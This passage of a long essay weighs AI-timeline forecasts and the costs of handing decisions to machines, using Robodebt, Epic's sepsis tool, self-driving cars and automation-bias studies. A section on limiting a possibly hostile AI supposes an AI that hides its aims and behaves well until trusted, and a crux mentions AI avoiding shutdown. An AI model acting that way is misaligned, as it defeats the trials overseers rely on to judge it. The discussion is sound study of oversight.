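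Most of Narayanan and Kapoor's obstacles don't apply to this argument, because an AI company can use its own models without waiting for regulators to approve them or for other people to change their habits. But experiments still need computers, and later discoveries may be harder to make. Progress will keep accelerating only if AI's help grows faster than these difficulties.

The scenario's authors have since put their forecasts on a firmer footing. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, described a simple way to date the "automated coder". This is AI good enough that the leading company would sooner fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The method starts from u₀, the number of times faster that AI already makes engineers, and assumes that the gain above 1 doubles every d months. After t months the speed-up is

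u(t) = 1 + (u₀ − 1) × 2^(t/d)

Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, estimated a current speed-up of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a speed-up of 20 at the milestone. The gain, which is the speed-up minus 1, has to grow from 1 to 19, or log₂(19) ≈ 4.2 doublings. That would take about 21 months, putting the milestone in May 2028. Other inputs give quite different dates.

| Speed-up in August 2026 | Doubling time | Automated coder arrives |
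|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 months | September 2027 |
| 2 | 5 months | May 2028 |
| 1.2 | 5 months | May 2029 |
| 2 | 10 months | early 2030 |

The inputs are uncertain enough to justify all of these rows. Anthropic's employees reported an average speed-up of 4 in April 2026, but people often overestimate how much a tool helps them. An earlier METR study measured a speed-up of between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was too low because developers who found AI most useful were less willing to take part. Even so, a big error in the starting value moves the date by only about a year, while a doubling time twice as long moves it by almost two. The forecast therefore depends mostly on how long the recent growth can last, which cannot be determined by surveying employees.

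### How both sides have changed their minds

Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, his co-author on the scenario, first moved their dates later and then much earlier. By January 2026 Lifland's median for AI that matches top experts at virtually every cognitive task was 2035. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August the group said its dates had barely changed.

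METR's report then changed these forecasts a great deal. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI was now speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 (80% of a doubling, counted multiplicatively, or 2^0.8). Three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. They all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, meaning AI that a company would choose over the best human researchers. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

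To speed up overall progress by a factor of 1.7, AI would have to make researchers more than 1.7 times as productive, because they also wait for computers to finish their experiments. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, went further and argued that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in its assessment.

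Lifland and colleagues tried several extrapolations, and most of them put the arrival of the superhuman researcher somewhere between mid-2027 and mid-2028. The methods rely heavily on data from Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. One extends what the company's staff report about their own productivity, another extends its chart of how many research tasks it has automated, and others start from METR's estimate. If Anthropic's recent progress was a one-off burst, all the forecasts would be wrong. They also assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

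Narayanan and Kapoor have also shifted, but they give no probabilities, so it is harder to say by how much. In their 2025 essay, they thought AI was more likely to take over AI research gradually than through a sudden moment of self-improvement. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they described their core thesis as an account of how technology affects society and called it "a very weak claim". By July 2026 the thesis had an explicit exception. Narayanan wrote in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) that the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as AI that improves itself. He added that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

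Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan now reply to the fast scenario by distinguishing between kinds of research AI can and can't do well. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but see a widening gap between tasks with checkable answers and open-ended ones. They had AI agents write research papers without a fixed target, and expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers. The AI Futures Project cites contrary evidence from another group. In that group's preliminary results, Anthropic's Opus 5 matched human experts in research taste, the ability to judge which ideas are worth trying. But those tasks had checkable answers, so both results could be right. A proof of a famous theorem doesn't settle the disagreement either, since a computer can check a proof.

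Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their tests as models improve, which should soon make this part of the dispute clearer. If agents start producing papers that reviewers accept, a shortage of computing power will be the main remaining reason to expect slow progress inside the laboratories.

Kokotajlo's group mostly forecasts when machines will pass certain thresholds, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor mostly forecast how long it will take people to hand decisions to machines and for the effects to follow. Both forecasts could be right. For example, machines could decide better than doctors by 2028, but most hospitals might not use them until 2045. The forecasts conflict only if superintelligence can remove the obstacles to adoption, for example by testing drugs so well in simulation that regulators stop asking for long trials. Kapoor and colleagues call the belief that it can do this technological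 determinism, and they would rather study how to speed up the trials.

### Forecasts that missed

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote in 1965 that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. By 1985 they could do very little of it. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton advised hospitals to stop training radiologists. He called it obvious that deep learning would do better than them within five years, though he said it might take ten. In the MASAI trial, whose latest results came out in 2026, radiologists still decided whom to call back.

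Simon and Hinton were wrong in different ways. Simon misjudged what computers would be able to do. Hinton was much closer to right in his forecast about reading images than in his advice about radiologists, who also examine patients, carry out procedures and discuss cases with other doctors. Narayanan and Kapoor's stages explain Hinton's mistake well but not Simon's.

More systematic records show errors in the opposite direction. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament on long-term risks that included questions about AI's near future. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave 8.6%. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached that standard in July 2025. Participants also underestimated AI's scores on several other benchmarks.

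These tournament results are better evidence than Simon's and Hinton's famous predictions. People remember those two because they were wrong, whereas the institute recorded everybody's forecasts in advance. But nearly all the tournament's AI questions were about tests with a clear score. Forecasters may therefore underestimate AI's test scores and overestimate what will follow from them in hospitals and offices. That would fit all of these cases, but there are too few to establish a rule.

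Few forecasters in this debate grade their own predictions, but Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) did so in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in the *AI 2027* scenario, and later raised this to about 75%. By August the AI Futures Project put it at 70% to 90%. *AI 2027* correctly predicted that the best Chinese models would trail by about half a year. It also predicted that the Chinese government would merge the country's AI projects, which had not happened. The public paid less attention to AI than the forecasters had expected, at least according to the survey they had chosen as a measure.

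The group's forecasts were too fast in 2025, but if METR is right about Anthropic, its August forecasts were too slow. Neither error shows whether the new forecast will be too fast or too slow. Forecasts that move this far in three months should have wide margins of error, and a government that planned around a single year would be assuming more precision than their record supports.

### Twenty-two people who tried to agree

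In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether the two sides would converge if they talked for long enough. It ran an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree, with 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics. The worried group were all specialists recommended by Effective Altruists and staff at the project's funder, Open Philanthropy. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters.

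Both groups estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or almost no economy. Over eight weeks they read, argued online and held video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, while the median worried participant spent 31.

The worried group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The final estimates still differed by a factor of more than 160. Little of this small change came from argument. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said it was because politicians and the public had started paying attention to AI after GPT-4's release.

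Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the result. The participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers by 2030 should change people's minds. One of the best was whether METR, then called ARC Evals, would find that AI systems could operate independently in dangerous ways, such as avoiding shutdown. Participants' own estimates implied that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair by only about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

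The answer to a question can greatly change one person's forecast and still do little to narrow a disagreement between two people. Suppose a worried forecaster at 25% would drop to 6.2% if a certain event happened and rise to 29.7% if it didn't. If the event has a 20% chance, the weighted average is still 25%, as it should be when estimates are consistent. The forecaster therefore can't expect to move towards the sceptics. The gap shrinks on average only when the two sides disagree about what the evidence will be or what it would mean, and most of what they disagreed about lay well beyond 2030.

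The groups were much closer when they considered a longer period and a wider range of harms. The sceptics saw a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a huge fall in population or very low well-being within a thousand years, and the worried group saw a 40% chance. Much of the original gap was therefore about how soon the harm would come and how severe it would be. The groups disagreed about when AI would far exceed people in every field, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

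The two sides started from different assumptions. Sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, and they distrusted long chains of theoretical reasoning. Worried participants began by observing that humans, as a more intelligent species, had driven many large mammals to extinction. No near-term benchmark tests either assumption, which helps explain why the cruxes did so little to narrow the disagreement.

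The finding that the two groups didn't converge is more reliable than the percentages they gave. The project had only 22 participants, and the institute chose them because they disagreed, so the two medians don't represent AI experts or forecasters in general. AI has also had three more years of progress since both groups answered.

### What podcast guests disagree about

A much larger study, *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026), looked at people who were not trying to agree. It covered 491 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, a series of long interviews with scientists, technologists and other public figures. The researchers used three language models to break down what guests said about AI's risks. Two models worked separately on each step, and a third compared their results and made the final choice.

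For each guest, the models listed the guest's conclusions and the premises behind them. They sorted the premises into present or past facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and values, and added premises the speaker had left unstated. They then paired each optimistic argument with each pessimistic one on the same topic, even if the speakers had never met, and looked for incompatible premises. They also identified root disagreements, which would remain even if the speakers settled their other disagreements.

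Yann LeCun, a computer scientist, and Roman Yampolskiy disagree mainly about how fast AI will improve and whether people can recover from its failures. Both regard human extinction as unacceptable, and they largely agree about what AI can do now. LeCun expects superintelligence to emerge gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and expects good AI systems to contain bad ones. Yampolskiy expects AI systems to modify themselves, and thinks the first disaster could leave no chance to recover.

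The table shows what share of root disagreements belongs to each type. The number in brackets is the share Koçak and colleagues would expect if speakers disagreed equally often about every kind of premise.

| Type of premise | Extinction | Jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Causes | 40.1% (28.6%) | 37.8% (29.0%) |
| Forecasts | 25.7% (10.7%) | 47.8% (18.9%) |
| Present or past facts | 19.0% (38.6%) | 7.5% (33.8%) |
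| Values | 11.1% (16.6%) | 6.7% (15.8%) |

In both debates, speakers disagree mostly about causes and forecasts. They mention many facts but seldom contradict each other about them. But in a third debate, about AI companions, forecasts were no more contentious than expected, and guests seemed to disagree more about what counts as a good human relationship, although there were too few arguments to be confident of that.

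These percentages depend on how the models classify premises, and the lines between categories are blurry. One root disagreement between LeCun and Yampolskiy is whether the history of finding countermeasures to new technologies applies to disasters nobody can recover from. The models classified this as factual, but it could just as well be causal. Two doctoral students checked whether the models had extracted 200 arguments properly and accepted 196 without reservation, but that is easier to judge than why two arguments conflict.

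The guests may also have held back, since people who talk for three hours in public don't always give their real reasons. More than 40% of the value premises were unstated, so the models had to infer them. One host chose all the guests, many of whom build or study AI. A podcast with judges, nurses and benefit claimants might well have produced more arguments about values.

The adversarial collaboration supports the finding on extinction, since its participants also differed mainly over what would happen and why. Extending the finding to bail or diagnosis is riskier, because people in those disputes are arguing about existing systems and often disagree about facts such as how many cancers a machine missed.

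### Profession, interest and values

Profession explains less of the disagreement than the 2023 project suggests. Only the specialists in that project were worried, not the superforecasters, but the institute had picked the groups for their opposing views. In LEAP's much larger sample, superforecasters expected AGI three years earlier than experts did. They also expected AI to manage eight-hour software tasks in 2028, while experts expected this in 2030. Computer scientists, including Narayanan, Yampolskiy and LeCun, are on every side.

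Financial interest is a better explanation for what companies say. In LEAP's first rounds, industry leaders expected far more from AI than the panel's experts did, and investors reward companies for promising fast progress. According to Cotra, Anthropic told investors shortly before its share sale that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration by AI. A company has an obvious reason to tell potential shareholders this, although it can also be sued for misleading them. The estimate from METR, which took no payment from Anthropic, broadly supports the statement.

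Financial interest explains little of the dispute between Kokotajlo and Narayanan, since neither is selling AI. Both have staked their reputations on a thesis, and Narayanan and Kapoor are turning theirs into a book. This might make them slow to change their minds, but both sides have publicly done so this year.

People's values are tied more closely to the policies they want than to the dates they forecast. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, because they think companies are not on track to make a superhuman researcher safe. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that such drastic measures would make matters much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. Each policy follows fairly directly from its forecast, but people with very different forecasts can also support the same policy. One sceptic in the 2023 project thought that a 1% chance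 of losing most of humanity called for the same response as a 25% chance, because both were far too high.

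## What it costs to hand decisions over too early or too late

Hospitals, courts and transport ministries can't wait for forecasters to agree, because companies are offering them systems now. An institution hands a decision over too early if the system decides worse than the people it replaces, and too late if people keep deciding after the system has become better.

Guarding against handing decisions over too early makes it more likely that they will be handed over too late, and vice versa. Suppose companies offer a health service 100 diagnostic tools, of which 70 are better than its doctors and 30 are worse, and a short trial measures each tool imperfectly. A low pass mark lets through 63 of the better tools and 12 of the worse ones, while a high pass mark lets through 42 of the better tools and 2 of the worse ones. The higher mark therefore keeps out ten more of the worse tools, but also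 21 more of the better ones. A longer trial would sort the tools more accurately, but patients would go without all 70 better tools while it ran.

### Weighing the two errors

In a simple model, an agency can hand decisions to a machine now or run a trial first. It believes with probability p that the machine is better than its staff. Using the machine gains g a year if it is better and loses d a year if it is worse, measured in lives, money or whatever else the agency counts. A harmless trial lasting w years would settle which is true. If the agency skips the trial and the machine is worse, the agency needs t years to notice and undo the handover.

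Waiting for the trial costs g × w if the machine is better and nothing if it is worse. Handing over now costs d × t if the machine is worse and nothing if it is better. The agency should therefore hand over now if

p × g × w > (1 − p) × d × t

Suppose the agency is 70% confident, the gain (g) is 100 a year, the loss (d) is 300 a year and the trial would take two years (w). The left side is 0.7 × 100 × 2 = 140, and the right side is 0.3 × 300 × t = 90t. The last column below gives the confidence the agency would need before skipping the trial, dt / (gw + dt).

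| Years to detect and undo a bad handover (t) | Expected cost of waiting | Expected cost of handing over now | Better choice | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 140 | 90 | Hand over | 60% |
| 2 | 140 | 180 | Wait | 75% |
| 5 | 140 | 450 | Wait | 88% |
| 10 | 140 | 900 | Wait | 94% |

If a bad handover would last ten years, raising the agency's confidence from 70% to 90% would not change the answer, because the expected loss from handing over would still be larger, at 300 against 180. Cutting the ten years to one would change the answer even at 70% confidence. Reversibility can therefore matter more than confidence, and an agency with a limited budget may do better to spend it on a way to reverse the handover quickly than on another accuracy study.

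An agency that hands decisions to a machine could still run the same comparison as a two-year trial, by sending some randomly chosen cases to staff, and would discover a mistake within two years. If the mistake lasts ten years, the other eight must have another cause, such as managers who never check, officials who hide what they know, or the dismissal of the people who used to do the work.

The model leaves out several things. Trials are seldom harmless or conclusive, and Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone cannot demonstrate that self-driving cars are safe before release. The machine in the model never improves, although some systems get better through use. The agency could also hand over a few cases first in a pilot scheme, which would limit the damage if the machine is bad. Because the model adds everyone's gains and losses together, a scheme would pass if it saved an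 agency slightly more money than it took from the people the agency serves. Finally, some mistakes cannot be reversed. If t has no limit, the right side is larger at any confidence short of certainty, which is close to Yampolskiy's argument against building general superintelligence.

### Robodebt

Australia handed decisions over too early in 2015, with a scheme that involved no AI. The Department of Human Services wanted to recover welfare payments from people who had under-reported their earnings. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes the method. The system took a person's annual income from tax records, divided it evenly across 26 fortnights, and compared the result with what the person had reported for each fortnight. If the average was higher, the department asked the person to prove that they had not under-reported. Anyone who failed to do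 so got a demand for repayment.

A person might earn A$26,000 in six months of work and then spend six months unemployed, truthfully reporting no income while on benefits. Averaged over the year, those earnings come to A$1,000 a fortnight. The system would count A$1,000 of hidden earnings in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits, and the person would have to find evidence to disprove it, in some cases from as far back as 2010. The method works for people who earn a steady wage all year, but those people don't usually claim unemployment benefits.

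The department planned to apply the measure to more than 850,000 cases and collect over A$1 billion, according to LSJ, an Australian legal magazine. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the Federal Court of Australia found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, an average of roughly A$4,100 each. The government had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them.

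Some officials had reason to expect this before the scheme began. LSJ reported that in November 2014 lawyers told the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, that averaging "did not accord with legislation". Ministers approved the scheme in March 2015 based on a proposal that mentioned neither the averaging nor the legal problem. By the end of 2016 people were complaining publicly that the debts were wrong, and in January 2017 the department paused the system.

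The mistake could have ended after 18 months, but in April 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, found that the system complied with the law, and the department started it again. The department kept raising debts from averages alone until November 2019, two months after the government's Solicitor-General advised that parts of the method were unlawful. In the model's terms, t was more than four years, counting only until the demands stopped.

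The evidence was never hard to obtain. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found, on the balance of probabilities, that one official had intentionally misled colleagues while they prepared the 2015 proposal and that another had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. It considered the admissible evidence too weak for prosecution. *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, APRA, quotes the head of the official inquiry as finding that none of four named oversight bodies, including the Ombudsman's office and the tribunal that hears welfare appeals, had hindered the scheme.

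On 23 June 2026, more than 11 years after ministers approved the Robodebt scheme, a court approved a further A$475 million in compensation for about 125,000 claimants. Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, called the scheme a "fiasco in public administration". Refunds and compensation can restore money, but SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) reported that some people went without food and some died by suicide as a result of the scheme.

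SBS News put the cost to the government above A$2.4 billion. That figure is roughly the sum of the unlawful debts and the two compensation settlements, so most of it is money the government had no right to. Even without those debts, a scheme meant to save money lost about A$660 million in settlements, plus the cost of running and investigating it.

Robodebt is weak evidence on whether a computer could assess welfare claims well, since a program with accurate fortnightly pay data might do it better than most clerks. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that agencies using automated decisions publish their rules and algorithms for outside experts to examine, and give people a clear way to seek review. It also asked the government to consider a body with the power to audit such systems. These measures would make it harder for a department to keep using a bad formula,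 though they would not make any formula more accurate.

### The Epic sepsis model

Anyone who knew how benefits worked could have found the flaw in Robodebt on paper, but the flaws in Epic's sepsis tool became clear only when outsiders compared its alarms with what happened to patients. Andrew Wong and colleagues (2021) did this in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, using 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's medical centre between December 2018 and October 2019. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of them (7%).

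Wong and colleagues examined the tool at an alarm level within Epic's recommended range, where it flagged 6,971 hospital stays. Of these, 843 involved sepsis, or about one in eight. The tool missed another 1,709 sepsis cases. Given one randomly chosen patient with sepsis and one without, it scored the patient with sepsis higher 63% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss and the 76% to 83% that Epic had reported.

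Most of the correct alarms were of little use because doctors were already treating the patient. Only 183 of the 843 patients had not received antibiotics in time. The hospital would therefore have had to respond to about 38 alarms for each patient whose treatment an alarm might have sped up. That may still be worthwhile, since sepsis kills and checking a patient may take only a few minutes. But nurses who find nothing wrong in seven out of eight checks may start to ignore the alarm, and then the hospital loses the benefit.

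The study appeared in June 2021, 20 months after the last hospital stay it covered. By then, hundreds of American hospitals had adopted the tool. Epic released an overhauled version in October 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients before using it. The new version came almost four years after the first stay in the Michigan data, and for part of that time hospitals elsewhere used the tool without good independent evidence.

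Nobody knows how many patients the tool harmed, if any. Doctors still decided whom to treat, so its main harms were probably wasted attention and perhaps false reassurance when no alarm sounded. These losses are smaller than Robodebt's, but a hospital could also have avoided them easily by running the tool for some months without showing staff the alarms, then checking the recorded alarms against patients' records. This is about as close to a harmless trial as real institutions get. With w under a year, the hospital would have lost little by waiting, even if the tool had turned out to be excellent.

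### Waiting for safer cars

Cars are a harder case because people die while regulators wait. More than 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016. In 2017, RAND's *The Enemy of Good* compared letting the public use self-driving cars once they were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer.

RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of the 500 scenarios that Nidhi Kalra and David Groves examined. If self-driving cars 10% safer than human drivers had gone on sale in 2020, become about 90% safer by 2035 and taken over 80% of driving within 40 years, they would have saved an estimated 1.1 million lives by 2070. If regulators had held them back until 2040, when they were nearly perfect, drivers would have switched faster, within 30 years, but the cars would have saved only 580,000 lives by 2070, about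 520,000 fewer.

Waiting to release autonomous cars did not save more lives in the long run in any of the scenarios. At best, it saved roughly as many as early release, but only if cars improved quickly without being in wide use, which RAND considered implausible. Early release also saved more lives over the first 15 years in nearly all conditions, according to passages from the study printed in Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*.

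The result depends heavily on assumptions about later years. A car that is only 10% safer saves very few people at first. If such cars did 5% of the country's driving, they would prevent about 185 of 37,000 deaths a year (37,000 × 0.05 × 0.1). Nearly all of the 1.1 million lives saved come from later improvement and wider use. Kalra and Groves (2017) say in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* that the model does not predict either of these. Users enter their own figures for how fast the cars spread and improve, how much they change the amount people drive, and how much safer ordinary cars become, and the model calculates the resulting deaths.

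Events since 2017 have weakened the assumption that large safety gains require wide use. Waymo achieved its large reduction in injury crashes over 271 million miles on city streets, less than 0.01% of what Americans drive in a year. But regulators allowed it to carry passengers in a few cities long before anyone could buy such a car, a middle course that neither of RAND's two policies covers.

Mozes (2017) reports in *Getting self-driving cars on the road soon might save lives* that Russ Martin of the Governors Highway Safety Association, which represents American state safety offices, called RAND's analysis "deeply speculative". Martin pointed out that experts did not agree on how to measure the cars' safety or compare it with people's. Kalra and Groves conceded this, and it is a serious problem for their more permissive policy. RAND had earlier estimated that demonstrating a 20% improvement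 in the death rate would take 5 billion miles of driving. Halving the improvement to 10% roughly quadruples the distance, to about 20 billion miles. No regulator could have known from deaths alone that a new car was 10% safer, so a 10% rule would have meant trusting the manufacturer or relying on indirect evidence.

Cheap and comfortable cars may also lead people to travel more. Litman (2018) gives the example in *Autonomous Vehicle Reality* of cars that crash 10% less per mile but increase travel by 12%. Total crashes would rise slightly, since 0.9 × 1.12 = 1.008. RAND's model can take extra travel into account, so the objection applies more to particular inputs than to the method. Extra travel matters much less for cars that are 80% safer, because travel would have to increase fivefold to cancel the gain.

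Phil Koopman, an engineer who specialises in the safety of self-driving cars, objects to judging them by total deaths alone. In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, he imagines that all cars become driverless and annual deaths fall from 40,000 to 10,000, but every victim is a child on a school crossing, hit by a speeding car that ran a red light. He argues that people would be right to reject this outcome even though it saves 30,000 lives a year. His own standard includes a death rate no worse than that of human drivers, but it also requires that the cars not shift danger onto groups such as pedestrians. He agrees with RAND that cars that meet the death-rate requirement should not have to wait until they are even safer on average.

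Kalra did not recommend releasing the cars the moment they passed the threshold. She warned that a backlash after one bad crash could stop the whole industry and cause the most deaths, and thought the right standard was probably somewhere between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. So far the backlash has been narrower. California suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business a year later, while Waymo kept expanding.

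RAND disclosed that Kalra's spouse was then president of a self-driving vehicle company, and said this had not influenced the work. Whether or not that is true, readers can test the study themselves, because its inputs are public and anyone can change them.

### Robophobia

Some scholars think people more often hand decisions over too late than too early. In the law review article *Robophobia*, law professor Andrew Keane Woods argues that people hold machines to an unreasonably high standard and tolerate far worse performance from one another. He says an algorithm should be judged by whether it outperforms the current method, not by whether it has flaws. He cites studies in which patients preferred a human diagnosis, and would pay more for it, even after researchers told them the machine was more accurate. Psychologists call this reluctance algorithm aversion.

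Woods does not claim that machines are always better. He accepts that badly designed algorithms have made racial discrimination worse and that people sometimes rely on machines too much. He also allows that some patients may benefit from a doctor's warmth and respect, so for them choosing the less accurate doctor need not be a mistake.

Woods's road examples are less convincing. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, and the state's governor stopped the company's tests. Woods contrasts this with the 1,010 people who died that year in crashes with human drivers on Arizona's roads, which led to no comparable action. But human drivers cover far more miles. Litman estimated that Uber's cars had driven themselves about two million miles. Human drivers cause roughly 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, so if Uber's cars had been as safe, the chance of any death over that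 distance would have been only about 2%. One death can't establish a rate, but it was good reason to suspect that these cars were dangerous. Woods also repeats an early police statement that no driver could have avoided the crash. Police later concluded that the safety driver could have avoided it by watching the road.

Woods also relies on Tesla's figures of one crash per 3.34 million miles with its driver-assistance system on, compared with one per 492,000 miles for American cars in general. Drivers use such systems mostly on motorways, where crashes are rarer, and are supposed to stay ready to take over. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about whether the software drives better than a person.

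The argument that delay does harm is stronger where good evidence favours the machine and institutions still do nothing. Even under the harshest assumption in the New York bail study, judges could have jailed about 18.5% fewer people with no increase in missed court dates by following the model. If that estimate is right, a court that declines to use the model keeps many people in jail each year for no benefit. These people can't find out who they are, so they can't sue, whereas Robodebt's victims received letters and eventually organised. Delay can do just as much harm as haste, but the people it harms are much harder to identify. Institutions that respond mainly to complaints will therefore tend to overlook the harm from delay, even when they notice the harm from haste.

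### Handing over part of a decision

An institution can use a machine without giving it full control. In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2026) work out how much discretion to give an AI when nobody knows whether it shares its users' aims. Wrong aims pose a different problem from ordinary error. More data should help a sepsis tool that makes mistakes because it lacks good data, but a tool with the wrong aims could use the same data to pick out the patients whom treatment would harm.

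In the model, a designer has to decide which patients get a risky treatment. A patient the treatment helps counts as +1, one it harms as −1, and an untreated patient as 0. The designer knows what share of each group the treatment would help, but not which patients. The AI may be able to identify those patients, and it either fully shares the designer's goal or tries to do as much damage as possible. The designer can limit the AI by fixing the share of patients it treats and by restricting the information it sees.

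The main example is easier to follow with 900 patients. The treatment would help 400 of them and harm 500. The designer gives the worst case a weight of 5/8 and the best case a weight of 3/8.

| | Treat 400, full information | Treat 150, restricted information | Treat nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best case | +400 | +150 | 0 |
| Worst case | −400 | −50 | 0 |
| Weighted score | −100 | +25 | 0 |

With full information, a friendly AI finds all 400 patients who would benefit, and a hostile one treats 400 who would not. With restricted information, an AI can identify up to 150 patients who are certain to benefit, but it can never select a group in which the treatment would help fewer than a third. A hostile AI that has to treat 150 patients must help at least 50 of them, so it can harm at most 100. The restriction makes the AI worth using, although its best possible result is much smaller.

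Fudenberg and Liang prove that when the AI has full information, every gain in the best case brings an equal loss in the worst case, however many treatments are allowed. Lowering the limit on treatments shrinks both equally, so a designer who puts more than half the weight on the worst case should not use the AI. Restricting the AI's information can improve this trade-off, but only if the restriction treats good and bad outcomes differently. If a treatment usually fails, the AI should be free to learn who would clearly benefit but not who would clearly suffer. The reverse holds if the treatment usually works.

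Such a restriction may be very hard to build. In the model, the designer can find or construct information with exactly the right limits, but a scan or a doctor's notes will often reveal likely benefit and likely harm together. A capable system may also infer more from its inputs than the designer expected.

The model also implies that, when benefit and harm count equally, the designer should start by handing over groups in which the treatment helps close to half the patients, and be slowest to hand over those in which it nearly always works or nearly always fails. In another of the paper's examples, the treatment helps 4/9 of younger adults, 7/10 of the middle-aged and 1/10 of the oldest patients. As the designer grows more cautious, the AI loses the oldest group first and the youngest last. This is almost the reverse of Sloman's expectation that machines would take the routine judgements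 and people would keep the uncertain ones. The two differ because Sloman was considering which tasks machines do well, while the model's rule is based on where a hostile machine is easiest to contain.

*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) also favours handing over selected decisions. It finds that delegating every kind of decision to an AI makes sense only if the AI's values match the person's own almost perfectly. Delegating one particular kind can make sense with a much looser match, since what matters then is how the AI behaves on those problems.

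Fudenberg and Liang assume the worst about a misaligned AI, which is probably too pessimistic for most systems. They leave partly aligned systems and what happens over time to later work. In their model, the designer chooses once and never learns from the results. They suggest that in a longer version, handing over a few decisions early could reveal whether the AI is aligned, at the risk of some early harm. That would work much like a trial, but an AI that hides its aims could behave well until people trusted it with more. In that case, a trial of w years would not settle whether the machine was better, and the agency would have to rely on keeping t short.

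## Why people hand decisions to computers before the evidence is in

Hundreds of American hospitals adopted Epic's sepsis tool before outsiders had tested it properly, and Australian officials kept Robodebt running for years after lawyers had warned them about it. Better evidence might not have stopped either group. Even when a machine's answer is wrong, it saves people the trouble of working one out and may save their employer the cost of paying them to.

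### Pilots and radiologists

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other available evidence shows the advice is wrong. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, the psychologist Linda Skitka described what became the classic experiment. Eighty students used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a map and several gauges. They had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marker, which happened 100 times over eight short flights.

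Half of the students also had a computer aid that announced these events and told them what to press. It failed to announce six events and gave wrong instructions for another six. Skitka had told the students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right.

| Average correct responses | Without the aid | With the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events where the aid was right | 71.9 | 83.0 |
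| 6 events it failed to announce | 5.8 | 3.6 |
| 6 events with a wrong instruction | about 6 | 2.1 |
| All 100 events | 83.7 | 88.7 |

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, compared with 3% for students without it. They also followed 65% of its wrong instructions, even though they underestimated its accuracy. On average they guessed that it was right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%.

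Yet the students with the aid did better overall. Each time it worked, they gave about 0.13 more correct responses, and each time it failed, they gave about 0.52 fewer. If their behaviour had stayed the same, the aid would have stopped helping only once it failed on about one event in five. Relying on it was therefore sensible in this task, where every event counted equally, but in a real cockpit the one event that the aid misses may matter more than all the others.

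Professional pilots made the same kind of mistake. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), nearly all the pilots in a flight simulator shut down an engine after a false fire warning. The researchers had reminded them beforehand that five other indicators could confirm a fire, and the pilots said afterwards that the warning alone was not enough. Skitka thought this was partly because people like shortcuts. People also make less effort when they share a task, and she thought this happens even when they share it with a computer.

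Mosier, Skitka and Heers tried making pilots more accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable did double-check more and make fewer errors, but this finding came only from a later analysis and may just mean that careful pilots feel more accountable. Some pilots also remembered seeing confirming evidence that had not been there.

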